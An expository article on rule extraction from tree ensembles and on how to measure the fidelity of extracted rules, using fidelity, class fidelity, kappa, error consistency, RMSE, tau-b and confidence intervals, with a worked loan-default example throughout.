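# How faithfully extracted rule sets reproduce the tree ensembles they summarise

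## From many trees to a short set of rules

A tree ensemble is a predictive model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, often hundreds, into one prediction. The two main kinds are random forests and gradient boosting. Both do well on tabular data, such as bank, hospital and factory records. They are hard to inspect because a person can follow any one tree but not the joint effect of all of them. Rule extraction is one way to address this. It produces, from a trained ensemble (the source ensemble), a short set of if-then rules that should give roughly the same predictions. Fidelity is the share of cases on which the rules and the source ensemble predict the same class.

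### How one tree predicts

A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests on the input variables. A case starts at the top, the root, takes a branch at each test according to its values, and ends in a leaf, which holds a prediction. Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past loans, 182 of which ended in default, and fits a small tree to them. The root tests whether the borrower missed two or more payments in the past year. If so, the next test is whether their debts exceed 40% of their income; if not, it is whether they have spent less than a year in their present job. Each of the four resulting leaves predicts a default probability, which is the share of its past loans that defaulted, and a class, which is whichever outcome was more common among them.

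| Path from root to leaf | Past loans | Defaults | Default probability | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Two or more missed payments; debts above 40% of income | 120 | 84 | 0.70 | default |
| B. Two or more missed payments; debts of 40% or less | 80 | 28 | 0.35 | repay |
| C. Fewer than two missed payments; under a year in the job | 200 | 40 | 0.20 | repay |
| D. Fewer than two missed payments; a year or more in the job | 600 | 30 | 0.05 | repay |

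Each line of the table is a rule that gives a prediction for cases meeting all of its conditions. Line A, for example, becomes "if the borrower missed two or more payments and owes more than 40% of income, predict default". A rule's coverage is the share of cases that match it, which is 12% for rule A. Each applicant reaches exactly one leaf of the tree and so matches exactly one of the four rules, which means the rules always give the same prediction as the tree.

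Fidelity is therefore not a problem with a single tree, but the number of rules can grow quickly with depth and with the number of trees. In the experiments of *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025), a single tree with five levels of tests held more than 25 rules, and the upper limit doubles with each further level. When Obregon (2026) tested a new extraction method in *RCProb*, the largest ensembles had 250 trees of up to six levels, which allows up to 16,000 rules. Each applicant would match 250 of those rules, one per tree, and the ensemble's answer depends on all of them.

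### Averaging and adding

A random forest grows its trees independently. Each tree trains on a random resample of the data, and each split chooses among a random subset of the variables, so the trees differ and some of their errors cancel. The forest then averages the trees' probabilities:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h_k(x)$$

Here *x* is the case, *K* is the number of trees and *h<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) is the probability of default according to tree *k*. In a forest of three trees, an applicant might land in leaf A of the first, which gives a probability of 0.70, and get 0.45 from each of the other two. The average is 0.53, so the forest predicts default, although two of its three trees would predict repayment on their own. The widely used Python library scikit-learn averages in this way (*Ensemble methods*). The original random forest instead gave each tree one vote for one class, so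 a forest with the same three trees would predict repayment for this applicant.

Gradient boosting grows its trees in sequence and fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones have left. The leaves hold scores, not probabilities. As in scikit-learn, the model adds them to a base score and transforms the total:

$$F(x) = F_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x), \qquad p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-F(x)}}$$

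*F*<sub>0</sub> is the base score, which is the same for everyone, and *f<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) is the contribution of tree *k*. The second formula, the logistic function, converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1 (softmax replaces it when there are more than two classes). In the loan data, a base score of −1.5 corresponds to the overall default rate of 18%. If three trees contribute 1.2, 0.6 and −0.1, adding them to the base score gives 0.2, which corresponds to a default probability of 0.55.

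A path through a boosted tree still yields the "if" part of a rule, but its leaf supplies only an adjustment, such as "add 1.2", which means little without the other trees' contributions. For a rule to end in "predict default", that class has to come from something other than the leaf.

### The steps of extraction

*Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees* (Deng, 2014) describes a procedure that recent studies still use for comparison. The program first lists the conditions along every path in every tree, down to the leaf or a chosen depth. It can discard the leaf's prediction at this point, which Deng says may be unreliable because a leaf in a forest is often based on only part of the training data.

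Many of a rule's conditions contribute little, so the program next shortens the rule. It removes one condition at a time and checks the relative rise in the rule's error. In Deng's worked example, the program drops a condition if the rise is below 5%. The rule starts with three conditions and is wrong for 10% of the cases it matches. Removing the third condition would double the error to 20%, so that condition stays. Removing the second raises the error only to 10.4%, a relative rise of 4%, so the program drops it. Removing the first as well would raise the error from 10.4% to 30%, so the first stays. Deng did not try to optimise the order of these checks, and a different order could leave a different rule. The shortened rule is easier to read and usually matches more cases, including some that the tree had sent to other leaves, perhaps with the opposite prediction.

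inTrees gives each rule a prediction, which is the most common real outcome among all the training cases that match the rule's conditions. It does this before shortening the rules, because a rule's error can't be computed without a prediction, and it can repeat the step afterwards. This step doesn't use the ensemble's predictions. If the ensemble predicts repayment for most of the applicants who match a rule, but most of them in fact defaulted, the rule will predict default.

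Thousands of rules remain, many of them near-duplicates, so the next step is to select among them. One filter turns each rule into a column of ones and zeros that records which training cases match it. It then keeps a small group of columns that together predict the outcome well, with a penalty for long conditions. The program builds an ordered list from the remaining rules. It picks the rule with the lowest error, and if rules tie, it prefers the one that matches more cases, then the shorter one. It deletes the matched cases, recomputes every rule's error on the remaining cases, and picks again.

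The last element is the default rule, which gives the prediction for every case that no other rule matches. In inTrees, it has no conditions and predicts the most common class among the cases still in the data. inTrees considers it alongside the other candidate rules in every round and ends the list when it selects the default rule.

The four loan rules illustrate the procedure, leaving out the shortening and the filter. Rule D is selected first because it has the lowest error, 5%. Rule C has the lowest error on the remaining 400 loans, 20%, and rule A has the lowest on the 200 left after that, 30%. Eighty loans remain, of which 28 defaulted. Rule B and a default rule of "repay" are each wrong for 35% of these, and the default rule is selected because it is shorter. The finished list is "D, C, A, otherwise repay", and it gives every applicant the same class as the tree. The much shorter list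 "A, otherwise repay" would do the same, but the procedure doesn't find it because each round selects for the lowest error, not for the fewest rules in the finished list.

The output of inTrees is a rule list, in which the first matching rule decides the prediction. In a rule set, all matching rules count. Obregon's version adds up the probabilities attached to the matching rules and rescales them to sum to one. A reader cannot judge the fifth rule in a list alone, because it applies only to cases that none of the first four match. A rule in a set contributes to the prediction for every case it matches, but the other matching rules may outweigh it.

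### Where the rules come from

inTrees belongs to a family of methods that take their rules from the source trees. *RuleCOSI+* (2023), by Obregon and Jung, belongs to it as well, but merges trees instead of picking paths from them. It turns the first tree into rules and joins each of these with each rule of the second tree, so that a merged rule holds where both of its parents hold. It then prunes and shortens the result before going on to the next tree. The class probabilities on its rules are, once again, the frequencies of real outcomes in the training data.

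Taking rules from a forest does not guarantee that they will reproduce its predictions, as Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) note about inTrees in *Interpreting Random Forests*, a comparison of twelve methods. Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022) write in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors* that methods that open up a model often achieve perfect fidelity by design, though the rules may be very complex. That can only hold for a method that keeps everything it extracts. inTrees and RuleCOSI+ open the model but then shorten, relabel and discard rules, guided by real outcomes.

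Another family of methods learns from the ensemble's predictions instead of its trees. The simplest version, which Mairhöfer and colleagues call oracle coaching, replaces the real outcomes in the training data with the forest's predictions and fits an ordinary decision tree to them. The paths of that new tree are the rules. The same study also trained three rule learners, SIRUS, node harvest and RuleFit, on the forest's predictions. Each grew new trees and took its rules from them, so even a rule that looks like a piece of the original forest comes from different trees. These methods at least have the right target, the ensemble's own predictions. They also have no shortage of examples, because an ensemble can classify any loan applicant, including invented ones, whereas a bank knows real outcomes only for the loans it has made.

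Rules can also be learned directly from real outcomes, without an ensemble. The usual example is an ordinary decision tree, such as the loan tree above, and both Obregon and Mairhöfer and colleagues include one for comparison. Obregon treats fidelity as not applicable to such a tree, because it is built without using the ensemble. One could still measure how often the tree and the ensemble agree, and the figure would often be high. Two models that are each correct on about 90% of cases must agree on at least about 80% of them, even if they were built independently. So when an extracted rule set has a fidelity of 80%, extraction may have contributed very little to that agreement.

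### Fidelity and accuracy

The fidelity criterion comes from work on neural networks in the 1990s. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, judged extracted rules by four criteria: fidelity, accuracy, consistency from one training run to the next, and comprehensibility. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented Trepan, a program that builds a decision tree by querying a trained network, and reported both fidelity and accuracy. Domingos (1998) did something similar for ensembles, using an ensemble of rule sets to classify many artificial examples and then training a single rule set on these together with the original data. Over 26 data sets, this single rule set kept on average 60% of the ensemble's accuracy gain over a single run of the rule learner, and was typically two to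 six times as complex as the rule set from that run.

Accuracy is the share of cases on which a model's prediction matches the real outcome, while fidelity is the share on which the extracted model agrees with the original. Both are usually high, which makes them easy to confuse, but Craven and Shavlik's results show how much they can differ. On a heart-disease data set, the network was right for 84.5% of the test cases and the extracted tree for 81.8%, and the two agreed on 94.1%. On a data set of DNA sequences, the accuracy gap was about the same, at 90.6% against 87.6%, but the network and tree agreed on only 85.7%. They gave different answers for about one sequence in seven because they made errors on different sequences.

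Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, showed that fidelity and accuracy can conflict. When the source model gets a case wrong, changing the rules to copy the mistake raises fidelity but lowers accuracy, and changing them to give the right answer does the reverse. Rules with perfect fidelity are exactly as accurate as the source model. Zhou concluded that researchers had been mixing up two aims. Only accuracy matters if the rules are meant to replace the original with a readable model, and only fidelity matters if they are meant to help someone understand the original. Zhou wrote about neural networks, but the argument does not depend on what is inside the model, and Bewley, in *Am I Building a White Box Agent*, extends it to black boxes in general.

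Obregon and Jung report that the rules from RuleCOSI+ had, on average, slightly lower classification errors than the source ensembles for five of the six ensemble algorithms they tested. This is useful to a lender who plans to replace the ensemble with the rules. But someone who studies the rules to find the ensemble's mistakes could miss some of them, because rules that make fewer errors must disagree with the ensemble on some of the cases it gets wrong.

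### Why validators read rules

A validator, who checks a model independently of its builders, is in the second position. The ensemble will stay in use, and the validator has to decide whether it should. Johansson and colleagues note that regulation in fields such as finance, law enforcement and medicine can require explanations of a model's predictions. Deng gives more practical reasons for wanting rules. People are reluctant to rely on a model they do not understand, and mistakes in building a model are hard to find without a readable account of it.

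The mistake Deng has in mind is leakage, in which a model learns from information it should not have. Imagine that the lender's data include a field for whether an account has gone to a collections agency. Accounts go there after default, so the field predicts default almost perfectly in old records but is useless for a new applicant. The rule "if the account is with a collections agency, predict default" would reveal the error at once. But if the shortening or selection step has dropped that rule, the validator sees a sensible list about missed payments and debts while the ensemble still uses the collections field. The list would then be misleading, which Johansson and colleagues consider the worst case for a low-fidelity model; at best, they say, such a model is not very useful.

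## Measuring agreement on a set of test cases

Written as a formula for *n* test cases, fidelity is

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\,r(x_i)=e(x_i)\,\right]$$

Here *e*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is the class that the ensemble predicts for case *i*, and *r*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is the class that the rules predict. The bracket counts as 1 if the two are the same and as 0 if they differ. Some authors report the complement, the share of cases on which the predictions differ. Mairhöfer and colleagues call it the misclassification rate, treating the forest's predictions as the truth. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare models, gives it the names disagreement, churn and jitter. The formula does not use real outcomes, so a lender can measure agreement on last week's applicants before it learns which of them will default.

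### When one class is rare

Suppose the lender tests its rules on 1,000 applicants. The ensemble flags 50 of them, meaning that it predicts default. The rules flag 30 of those 50 and 10 others.

| | Rules flag | Rules do not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble flags | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Ensemble does not flag | 10 | 940 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The predictions match for 30 + 940 = 970 applicants, so fidelity is 97%. But the default rule alone, which predicts "repay" for every applicant, would match the ensemble on 950 applicants and score 95%. All the other rules together add two percentage points.

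Class fidelity is the same count restricted to the cases that the ensemble assigns to one class. The rules flag 30 of the 50 applicants the ensemble flags, which is 60%, and agree with the ensemble on 98.9% of the other 950. Overall fidelity is the average of the two, weighted by number of cases, so the flagged applicants get only a twentieth of the weight. The lender turns these applicants down, and the rules fail to account for two in five of them. *TE2Rules* (Lal, Chen and Mithal, 2022) therefore reports fidelity on the ensemble's positive predictions separately from overall fidelity.

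Class fidelity can also mislead, because a rule that flags all 1,000 applicants scores 100% on the flagged class. To catch this, the validator can also measure how many of the applicants flagged by the rules are flagged by the ensemble. The ensemble flags 30 of the 40 applicants whom the rules flag, or 75%. Someone who uses the rules to guess the ensemble's prediction needs this second figure, because it is the chance that a guess of "default" is right.

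Cohen's kappa condenses the table into one number by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement *p<sub>o</sub>* is the fidelity, 0.97. The expected agreement *p<sub>e</sub>* is what the rules would achieve if they flagged the same number of applicants but picked them at random. The ensemble and the rules would then both flag an applicant with probability 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002, and neither would with probability 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.912, so *p<sub>e</sub>* is 0.914. Kappa is the agreement above chance, 0.97 − 0.914 = 0.056, divided by the maximum possible, 1 − 0.914 = 0.086, which gives about 0.65.

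| | Fidelity | Class fidelity, flagged | Class fidelity, not flagged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rules | 97% | 60% | 98.9% | 0.65 |
| Never flag | 95% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Always flag | 5% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa by imagining a second classifier that copies the first one's answer with some probability and otherwise picks a class at random. If both classifiers predict each class equally often, kappa equals the probability of copying. If they do not, as here, their formula corrects the probability for the difference in rates, giving 0.59 for the loan table. The rules therefore agree with the ensemble about as well as a program that copies its answer for 59% of applicants and, for the rest, ignores the application and flags about one in forty.

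Kappa also cannot reach 1 when the rules and the ensemble flag different numbers of applicants. Rules that flag only 40 applicants must miss at least 10 of the ensemble's 50, so kappa can be at most 0.88. The same fidelity can also correspond to very different kappas. If the ensemble and the rules each flagged half of all applicants, a fidelity of 97% would correspond to a kappa of 0.94. A kappa from one portfolio is therefore hard to compare with one from a portfolio where defaults are rarer. If neither model flags anyone in the test set, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

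*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which tries to describe neural networks for tabular data with simple rules, accepts a rule only if its average kappa is at least 0.8 and its accuracy is, on average, within three percentage points of the network's. The kappa requirement is meant to exclude rules that match the network's accuracy but get different cases right. If applied to a single data set, it would exclude the loan rules, which have a kappa of 0.65, although they are certain to meet the accuracy requirement.

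### What fidelity implies about accuracy

That certainty comes from a simple bound. Wherever the rules and the ensemble predict the same class, they are both right or both wrong, so these cases contribute equally to the two accuracies. Any difference in accuracy must come from the cases on which they disagree. Let *u* be the share of all cases on which only the rules are right, and *v* the share on which only the ensemble is right. Then, writing *a<sub>r</sub>* and *a<sub>e</sub>* for the accuracies of rules and ensemble and *F* for fidelity,

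$$a_r - a_e = u - v, \qquad u + v \le 1 - F, \qquad \text{so} \quad |a_r - a_e| \le 1 - F$$

If the ensemble is right on 90% of test cases and the rules agree with it on 95% (their fidelity), the rules' accuracy lies between 85% and 95%. It is 85% if the ensemble is right on every case where they disagree, and 95% if the rules are right on all of those cases. This calculation requires all three figures to come from the same test cases, so an ensemble's accuracy on last year's loans cannot be combined with the rules' fidelity on this year's applicants.

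*Similarity of Neural Network Models* uses the error rates of two models to bound how often they disagree. The disagreement rate is at least the difference between the two error rates and at most their sum. Two equally accurate models can therefore still disagree on many cases, so equal accuracy is weak evidence that a rule set reproduces its ensemble.

Kappa does not solve this problem, because it corrects for how often each class is predicted but not for how accurate the models are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two models with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors are both right on 81% of cases. With two classes, they also make the same mistake on another 1%, so they agree on 82%. If the classes are equally common, that gives a kappa of 0.64, almost the same as for the loan rules, although neither model has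 learned from the other.

Error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses to compare image classifiers with people, does correct for accuracy. It applies the kappa formula to whether each answer is right or wrong, so the expected agreement is the 82% just calculated, and two models with unrelated errors score zero. In Craven and Shavlik's figures for trees extracted from neural networks, error consistency comes to 0.79 on the heart-disease data, where network and tree agreed on 94.1% of cases, but only 0.27 on the DNA data, where they agreed on 85.7%. Most of the agreement on the DNA data arose because both models were usually right.

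Error consistency requires real outcomes, which fidelity does not, and it is reliable only when there are two classes. Goel and colleagues note that it counts any case that both models get wrong as agreement. If a loan belongs in risk grade B, but the ensemble puts it in A and the rules put it in C, error consistency counts a match, while fidelity correctly counts a mismatch.

The accuracy bound also assumes that someone can mark each prediction right or wrong on its own. Bewley describes earlier experiments with decision trees that imitated car-driving programs. The largest trees were more than 99.9% accurate on unseen test data, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as effective at avoiding crashes. A driving program's decisions affect the situations that come next, so a few deviations can matter a great deal. The bound does hold for a loan model, which makes one prediction per applicant.

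### The fidelity-accuracy dilemma

An earlier rule extraction algorithm by Zhou and colleagues could produce rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, or the reverse, depending on its settings. Zhou's 2004 paper starts from the question of which setting a user should prefer. The user has to choose because rules that copy the source model's mistakes cannot also match the real outcomes on those cases.

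In the loan table, the ensemble flags 20 applicants whom the rules do not. Suppose that 8 of them later defaulted and 12 repaid. Adding a rule that flagged only the 8 defaulters would raise both fidelity and accuracy by 0.8 points, whereas adding one that flagged only the 12 who repaid would raise fidelity by 1.2 points and lower accuracy by the same amount. Fidelity and accuracy conflict only where the ensemble is wrong, so the conflict shrinks as the ensemble becomes more accurate. Rules that were right about every applicant would still agree with a 90% accurate two-class ensemble on 90% of cases.

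Zhou proposes judging rules by accuracy or by fidelity, depending on their purpose, and regards replacing the model as the main goal of rule extraction and understanding it as a secondary one. For a validator, understanding the model is the main goal. The 12 applicants, for example, are creditworthy people whom the ensemble would turn down, and a validator wants to find the pattern that leads it to do so. A rule set that leaves out this pattern is more accurate but less useful for checking. Bewley calls it "an actively bad result" if the readable model does better than the black box, because this may obscure the black box's limitations. On this view, a summary meant for checking should copy the ensemble's errors too.

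That is a sound reason not to select rules for their accuracy. It is less clear that accuracy is "useless" for this purpose, as Zhou writes, because a validator can use it to work out how many of the source model's errors the rules reproduce. With two classes, exactly one of the models is right whenever they disagree, so *u* + *v* equals 1 − *F*, and the share of cases on which only the rules are right is

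$$u = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - F + a_r - a_e\right)$$

In Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease results, this share is 1.6% of cases. The network was wrong on 15.5%, so the tree repeated about 90% of its errors. On the DNA data, the network was wrong on 9.4% of cases and the tree was right on more than half of those (5.7% of all cases), so it repeated only about 40% of the errors. Someone looking for the DNA network's weaknesses in the extracted tree would have missed most of them, and the fidelity of 85.7% and the three-point gap in accuracy give little indication of that.

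Some methods select rules for accuracy as well as for agreement with the ensemble. Spisic and Xu (2016), in *Selecting Decision Rules from Tree Ensembles*, score each leaf of each tree on the cases that reach it, multiplying how often the rule and the ensemble are both right or both wrong by the accuracy of the rule and the accuracy of the ensemble. On a credit-rating data set, the best rule covered customers over 33 with high incomes and fewer than five credit cards. The rule and the forest were each right for 99.0% of these customers, and the score was 0.98. This method suits Spisic and Xu's aim of finding reliable statements about customers. But a rule that perfectly reproduced the forest's predictions for a group in which the forest was often wrong would get a low score because of the forest's errors, and would probably not be selected.

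### Probabilities, amounts and rankings

Comparing classes discards information when the ensemble produces a number, such as a default probability or an expected loss. Goel and colleagues give a pair of examples. Two models that put the probability of a class at 0.49 and 0.51 count as disagreeing, although they are nearly identical, while models that put it at 0.51 and 0.99 count as agreeing. The usual measures for numbers are the root mean squared error (RMSE) and R². To measure fidelity, one computes both against the ensemble's predictions *p<sub>i</sub>* instead of real outcomes, with *q<sub>i</sub>* for the rules' predictions and *p̄* for the ensemble's average prediction:

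$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-q_i)^2}, \qquad R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (p_i-q_i)^2}{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}$$

Five applicants are enough to show how they behave. The first set of rules below can give only the four default probabilities from the leaves of the small loan tree. The second always gives exactly half the ensemble's probability.

| Applicant | Ensemble | First rules | Second rules |
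|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.225 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.365 |

The first rules have an RMSE of 0.049, or about five percentage points of default probability, and an R² of 0.96. The second rules have an RMSE of 0.20 and an R² of 0.41. RMSE is in the units of the prediction, so a reader can judge whether an error of that size matters. Because it squares the differences, one large miss, such as the ten points for applicant 4, raises it more than several small ones. R² has no units and compares the rules with a constant prediction equal to the ensemble's average. That constant scores 0, much as the rule that never flags anyone gets a kappa of 0. R² is negative if the rules do worse than the constant.

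Mairhöfer and colleagues use RMSE for forests that predict amounts. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses RMSE for probabilities, on 50,000 artificial cases close to the case being explained. *φ-Table* (2025), which summarises a black-box model as a table of regression coefficients, defines fidelity as R².

A third option is to compare log-odds, the scale on which a gradient boosting model adds up its trees' outputs. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) reports a mean absolute difference in log-odds of 0.126 between clinical models and a language model's approximations of them, against 0.186 for an analyst's approximations. A difference of 0.126 would move a predicted risk of 50% by about three percentage points but a risk of 5% by only 0.6. Comparing log-odds therefore gives full weight to differences among low risks, which barely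 affect an RMSE on probabilities. Log-loss and calibration error, which Obregon reports beside fidelity, compare the probabilities with real outcomes rather than with the original model's predictions.

Sometimes only the order matters, for instance when a bank sends the riskiest tenth of its applications to a loan officer. Kendall's tau compares every pair of cases. A pair is concordant if the rules and the ensemble put the two cases in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. The version called tau-b allows for ties:

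$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_r)(C+D+T_e)}}$$

*C* and *D* are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, *T<sub>r</sub>* is the number of pairs that only the rules tie, and *T<sub>e</sub>* is the number that only the ensemble ties. The value is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The second rules halve every probability, which leaves the order unchanged, so they score 1 even though their R² is poor and they fail to flag applicant 5. The first rules score 0.95 because they tie applicants 1 and 2.

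Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, use tau-b to study readable rules for financial decisions. Their source model is a single equation rather than a tree ensemble, but the measurement is the same. The equation multiplies the input variables, each raised to a power. They dropped the variables with the smallest powers, then kept only the direction of each remaining effect, which gives statements of the form "predict default when these values are high and those are low". They measured performance on real outcomes by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the highest-scoring cases are mostly real defaults.

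On a data set of 30,000 credit customers, of whom 22% defaulted, the full equation scored 0.380 and the directional rule 0.381. The rule predicted as well as the equation but ranked the customers noticeably differently. Tau-b between the two was only 0.744, so if there are few ties, they put about 13% of all pairs of customers in opposite orders. On a second data set, of consumer loans, the same simplification lowered performance from 0.886 to 0.642, and tau-b was only 0.568.

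A low tau-b can also make a change look more harmful than it is. On card transactions, of which 0.17% were fraudulent, dropping variables hardly changed performance (0.677 to 0.675), but tau-b was 0.698. Almost every pair in such data consists of two legitimate transactions, and tau-b gives their order as much weight as that of any other pair. Reversing that order would make little difference to a bank that investigates only the highest scores.

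Ties also limit tau-b, because a short rule list can give only as many different probabilities as it has rules. If it sorts applicants into four groups of equal size, in exactly the ensemble's order, tau-b still cannot exceed about 0.87. Lumadjeng and colleagues met a related problem when they tried to predict tau-b from the fitted equation and the training data alone. Their prediction was off by 0.017 on average on three data sets, but by 0.236 on the fourth, where the main variables were small whole-number counts that produced many tied scores.

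### How precise the figures are

All these measures vary with the cases that happen to be in the test set. For a share such as fidelity, a common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If *F* is the fidelity on *n* independently drawn cases, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{F+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{F(1-F)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

With 950 agreements in 1,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval for fidelity runs from about 93.5% to 96.2%. Four times as many cases would halve its width. This uncertainty also affects the accuracy bound. If the true fidelity is 93.5%, rules extracted from a 90% accurate ensemble could be only 83.5% accurate.

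In the loan example, the rule that never flags anyone agrees with the ensemble on 950 of 1,000 applicants. The actual rules agree on 970, which gives an interval of 95.7% to 97.9%. The two intervals overlap, but the test can still distinguish the rule sets because both were tested on the same applicants. The better comparison uses only the cases where they differ, which are the 40 applicants whom the rules flag. The rules match the ensemble on 30 of these, and the never-flag rule matches it on the other 10. If the two were equally faithful, a split at least that uneven would occur about twice in a thousand tests. This comparison is called McNemar's test. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), which compares automated judges of language models' reasoning, relies on it for the same reason and uses Wilson intervals only as a description.

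Class fidelity is much less precise because it rests on few cases. If the rules reproduce 30 of the ensemble's 50 flags, the interval is 46% to 72%, so the true share could be below half or almost three-quarters. Narrowing the interval to about five points either way would take about 370 flagged applicants, or 7,400 applicants in all if the ensemble flags 5%. That would be a large test set if the outcomes had to be known, but to measure fidelity the lender needs only applications, which the ensemble can classify in bulk.

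Kappa has no equally simple formula, and *Beyond accuracy* notes that the interval Cohen originally proposed for it turned out to be wrong. Klein and colleagues recommend the bootstrap instead. A program draws 1,000 cases at random with replacement from the 1,000 test cases, so some appear several times and others not at all. It computes kappa on this sample, repeats this many times and reports the range of the middle 95% of the values. The same program works for R² and tau-b. In simulations of error consistency with a true value of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found intervals about 0.2 wide even with 400 cases, and wider ones when the classifiers were nearly always right. For the loan table, a corrected large-sample formula gives an interval for kappa of about 0.53 to 0.77. A second rule set with a kappa of 0.70 on these 1,000 applicants would not clearly be better than the first.

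## Whether measured agreement holds for new cases, subgroups and single cases

Rules usually agree with the ensemble more often on the cases used to extract them than on new ones. Extraction compares many candidate rules and keeps those that fit best, and some of them fit best by luck. Obregon relates this to what statisticians call the winner's curse.

Suppose a lender extracts 50 rule lists with different lengths and settings. Each agrees with the ensemble on 90% of all applicants, but the lender tests them on only 100. By chance, some lists will match the ensemble on 87 and others on 93, and the best of the 50 will typically match on about 96. That list will still agree with the ensemble on only 90% of new applicants. The figure of 96 assumes that the lists' errors are independent. Lists from the same ensemble share many of their errors, so the best score would overstate agreement by less.

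Chance affects measured fidelity most for rules that match few cases. If the ensemble flags 80% of the applicants who match a rule, there is about a one-in-three chance that it flags all five in a sample of five, and the rule then appears to have perfect fidelity.

Johansson and colleagues measured the inflation on 25 data sets by fitting decision trees to the predictions of neural networks. On average, the fidelity implied by the training cases in the leaves was six percentage points higher than the fidelity on test cases. On a sonar data set with 208 cases and 60 input variables, the training cases implied a fidelity of about 91%, but fidelity on test cases was 71.5%. On a data set with 306 cases and three variables, where the trees had far fewer possible splits to choose from, the difference was under one percentage point.

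A random forest is often right on nearly all of its training cases, including those it would get wrong if they were new. On training data, agreeing with the forest is therefore almost the same as agreeing with the real outcomes. These data contain few of the mistakes that a validator most wants the rules to reproduce.

### Keeping the final test separate

*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) avoids both problems by dividing the data into four parts. With the same split, 5,000 of 10,000 past applications would be used to train the source model, 3,000 to extract the rules, 1,000 to choose among versions of the rules and 1,000 to run the final test.

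The third part is for decisions such as how many rules to keep, how many cases a rule must match, and the probability at which the rules predict default. The lender should look at the fourth part only after making all these decisions. If it sees the final figure and then adjusts a threshold to improve it, it has used the fourth part to choose the rules, and the figure is too high for the same reason as before.

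When data are scarce, nested cross-validation uses every case for testing in turn. The lender divides the data into, say, ten parts and sets one aside. It divides the other nine again to compare settings, then uses the best setting to extract rules from all nine. It then measures fidelity on the part set aside. After ten rounds, the average shows how faithful the procedure's rules tend to be, but not how faithful any particular list is, because each round produces a different one. A validator who has to judge a finished list therefore learns more from a separate test set, which is usually easy to get because it requires no outcomes.

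### Real, artificial and later cases

A test set of held-out real cases shows how often the rules and the ensemble disagree in ordinary use, but it contains few unusual cases. If a combination of values occurs once in 5,000 applications, a test set of 1,000 has an 82% chance of missing it.

Artificial cases can fill such gaps, and Craven and Shavlik used them earlier in Trepan. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) generate them by first fitting a mixture of bell curves to the real inputs. To split a leaf of the growing tree, their program draws cases from this mixture that meet every condition on the path to that leaf, has the source model classify them, and chooses the split that best separates the classes.

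An ordinary tree has less data for each split as it grows. With 97 patients, three levels of splits leave about a dozen per leaf on average. On a prostate-cancer data set of that size, the tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a random forest had a fidelity of 0.90 on held-out patients, against 0.82 for a tree grown by the standard CART algorithm. On a breast-cancer data set with 569 patients, the gap was smaller, with scores of 0.957 and 0.945. These figures are F1 scores, which combine class fidelity with the share of cases flagged by the rules that the source model also flags. In the earlier loan table, these two measures were 60% and 75%, which gives an F1 score of 0.67.

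Bastani and colleagues also prove that the extracted tree converges, as the number of artificial cases grows, to the tree their program would grow from unlimited artificial data. That tree can still differ from the forest, so the proof does not imply high fidelity. The proof also applies only to inputs drawn from the fitted statistical model.

That model treats the variables as unrelated within each bell curve, so it can produce impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job. The ensemble classifies them anyway. If a validator tests on such inputs, they can reverse the ranking of two rule lists. Suppose half of the artificial applicants are realistic:

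| | Fidelity, realistic applicants | Fidelity, impossible applicants | Fidelity, all artificial applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First list | 97% | 80% | 88.5% |
| Second list | 93% | 92% | 92.5% |

The second list matches the ensemble better on the artificial inputs, but the first matches it better for people who might actually apply. Bastani and colleagues avoid this problem by using artificial inputs only to build the tree and measuring its fidelity on real ones.

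Artificial cases are more useful for a specific question. A validator can look for the leak through the collections field by copying real applications, changing that field to "yes", and comparing the predictions of the rules and the ensemble. If the ensemble switches to "default" and the rules do not, the rules have left out something important. Finding no disagreement is weaker evidence, because even a large sample cannot prove that the two agree on every possible input.

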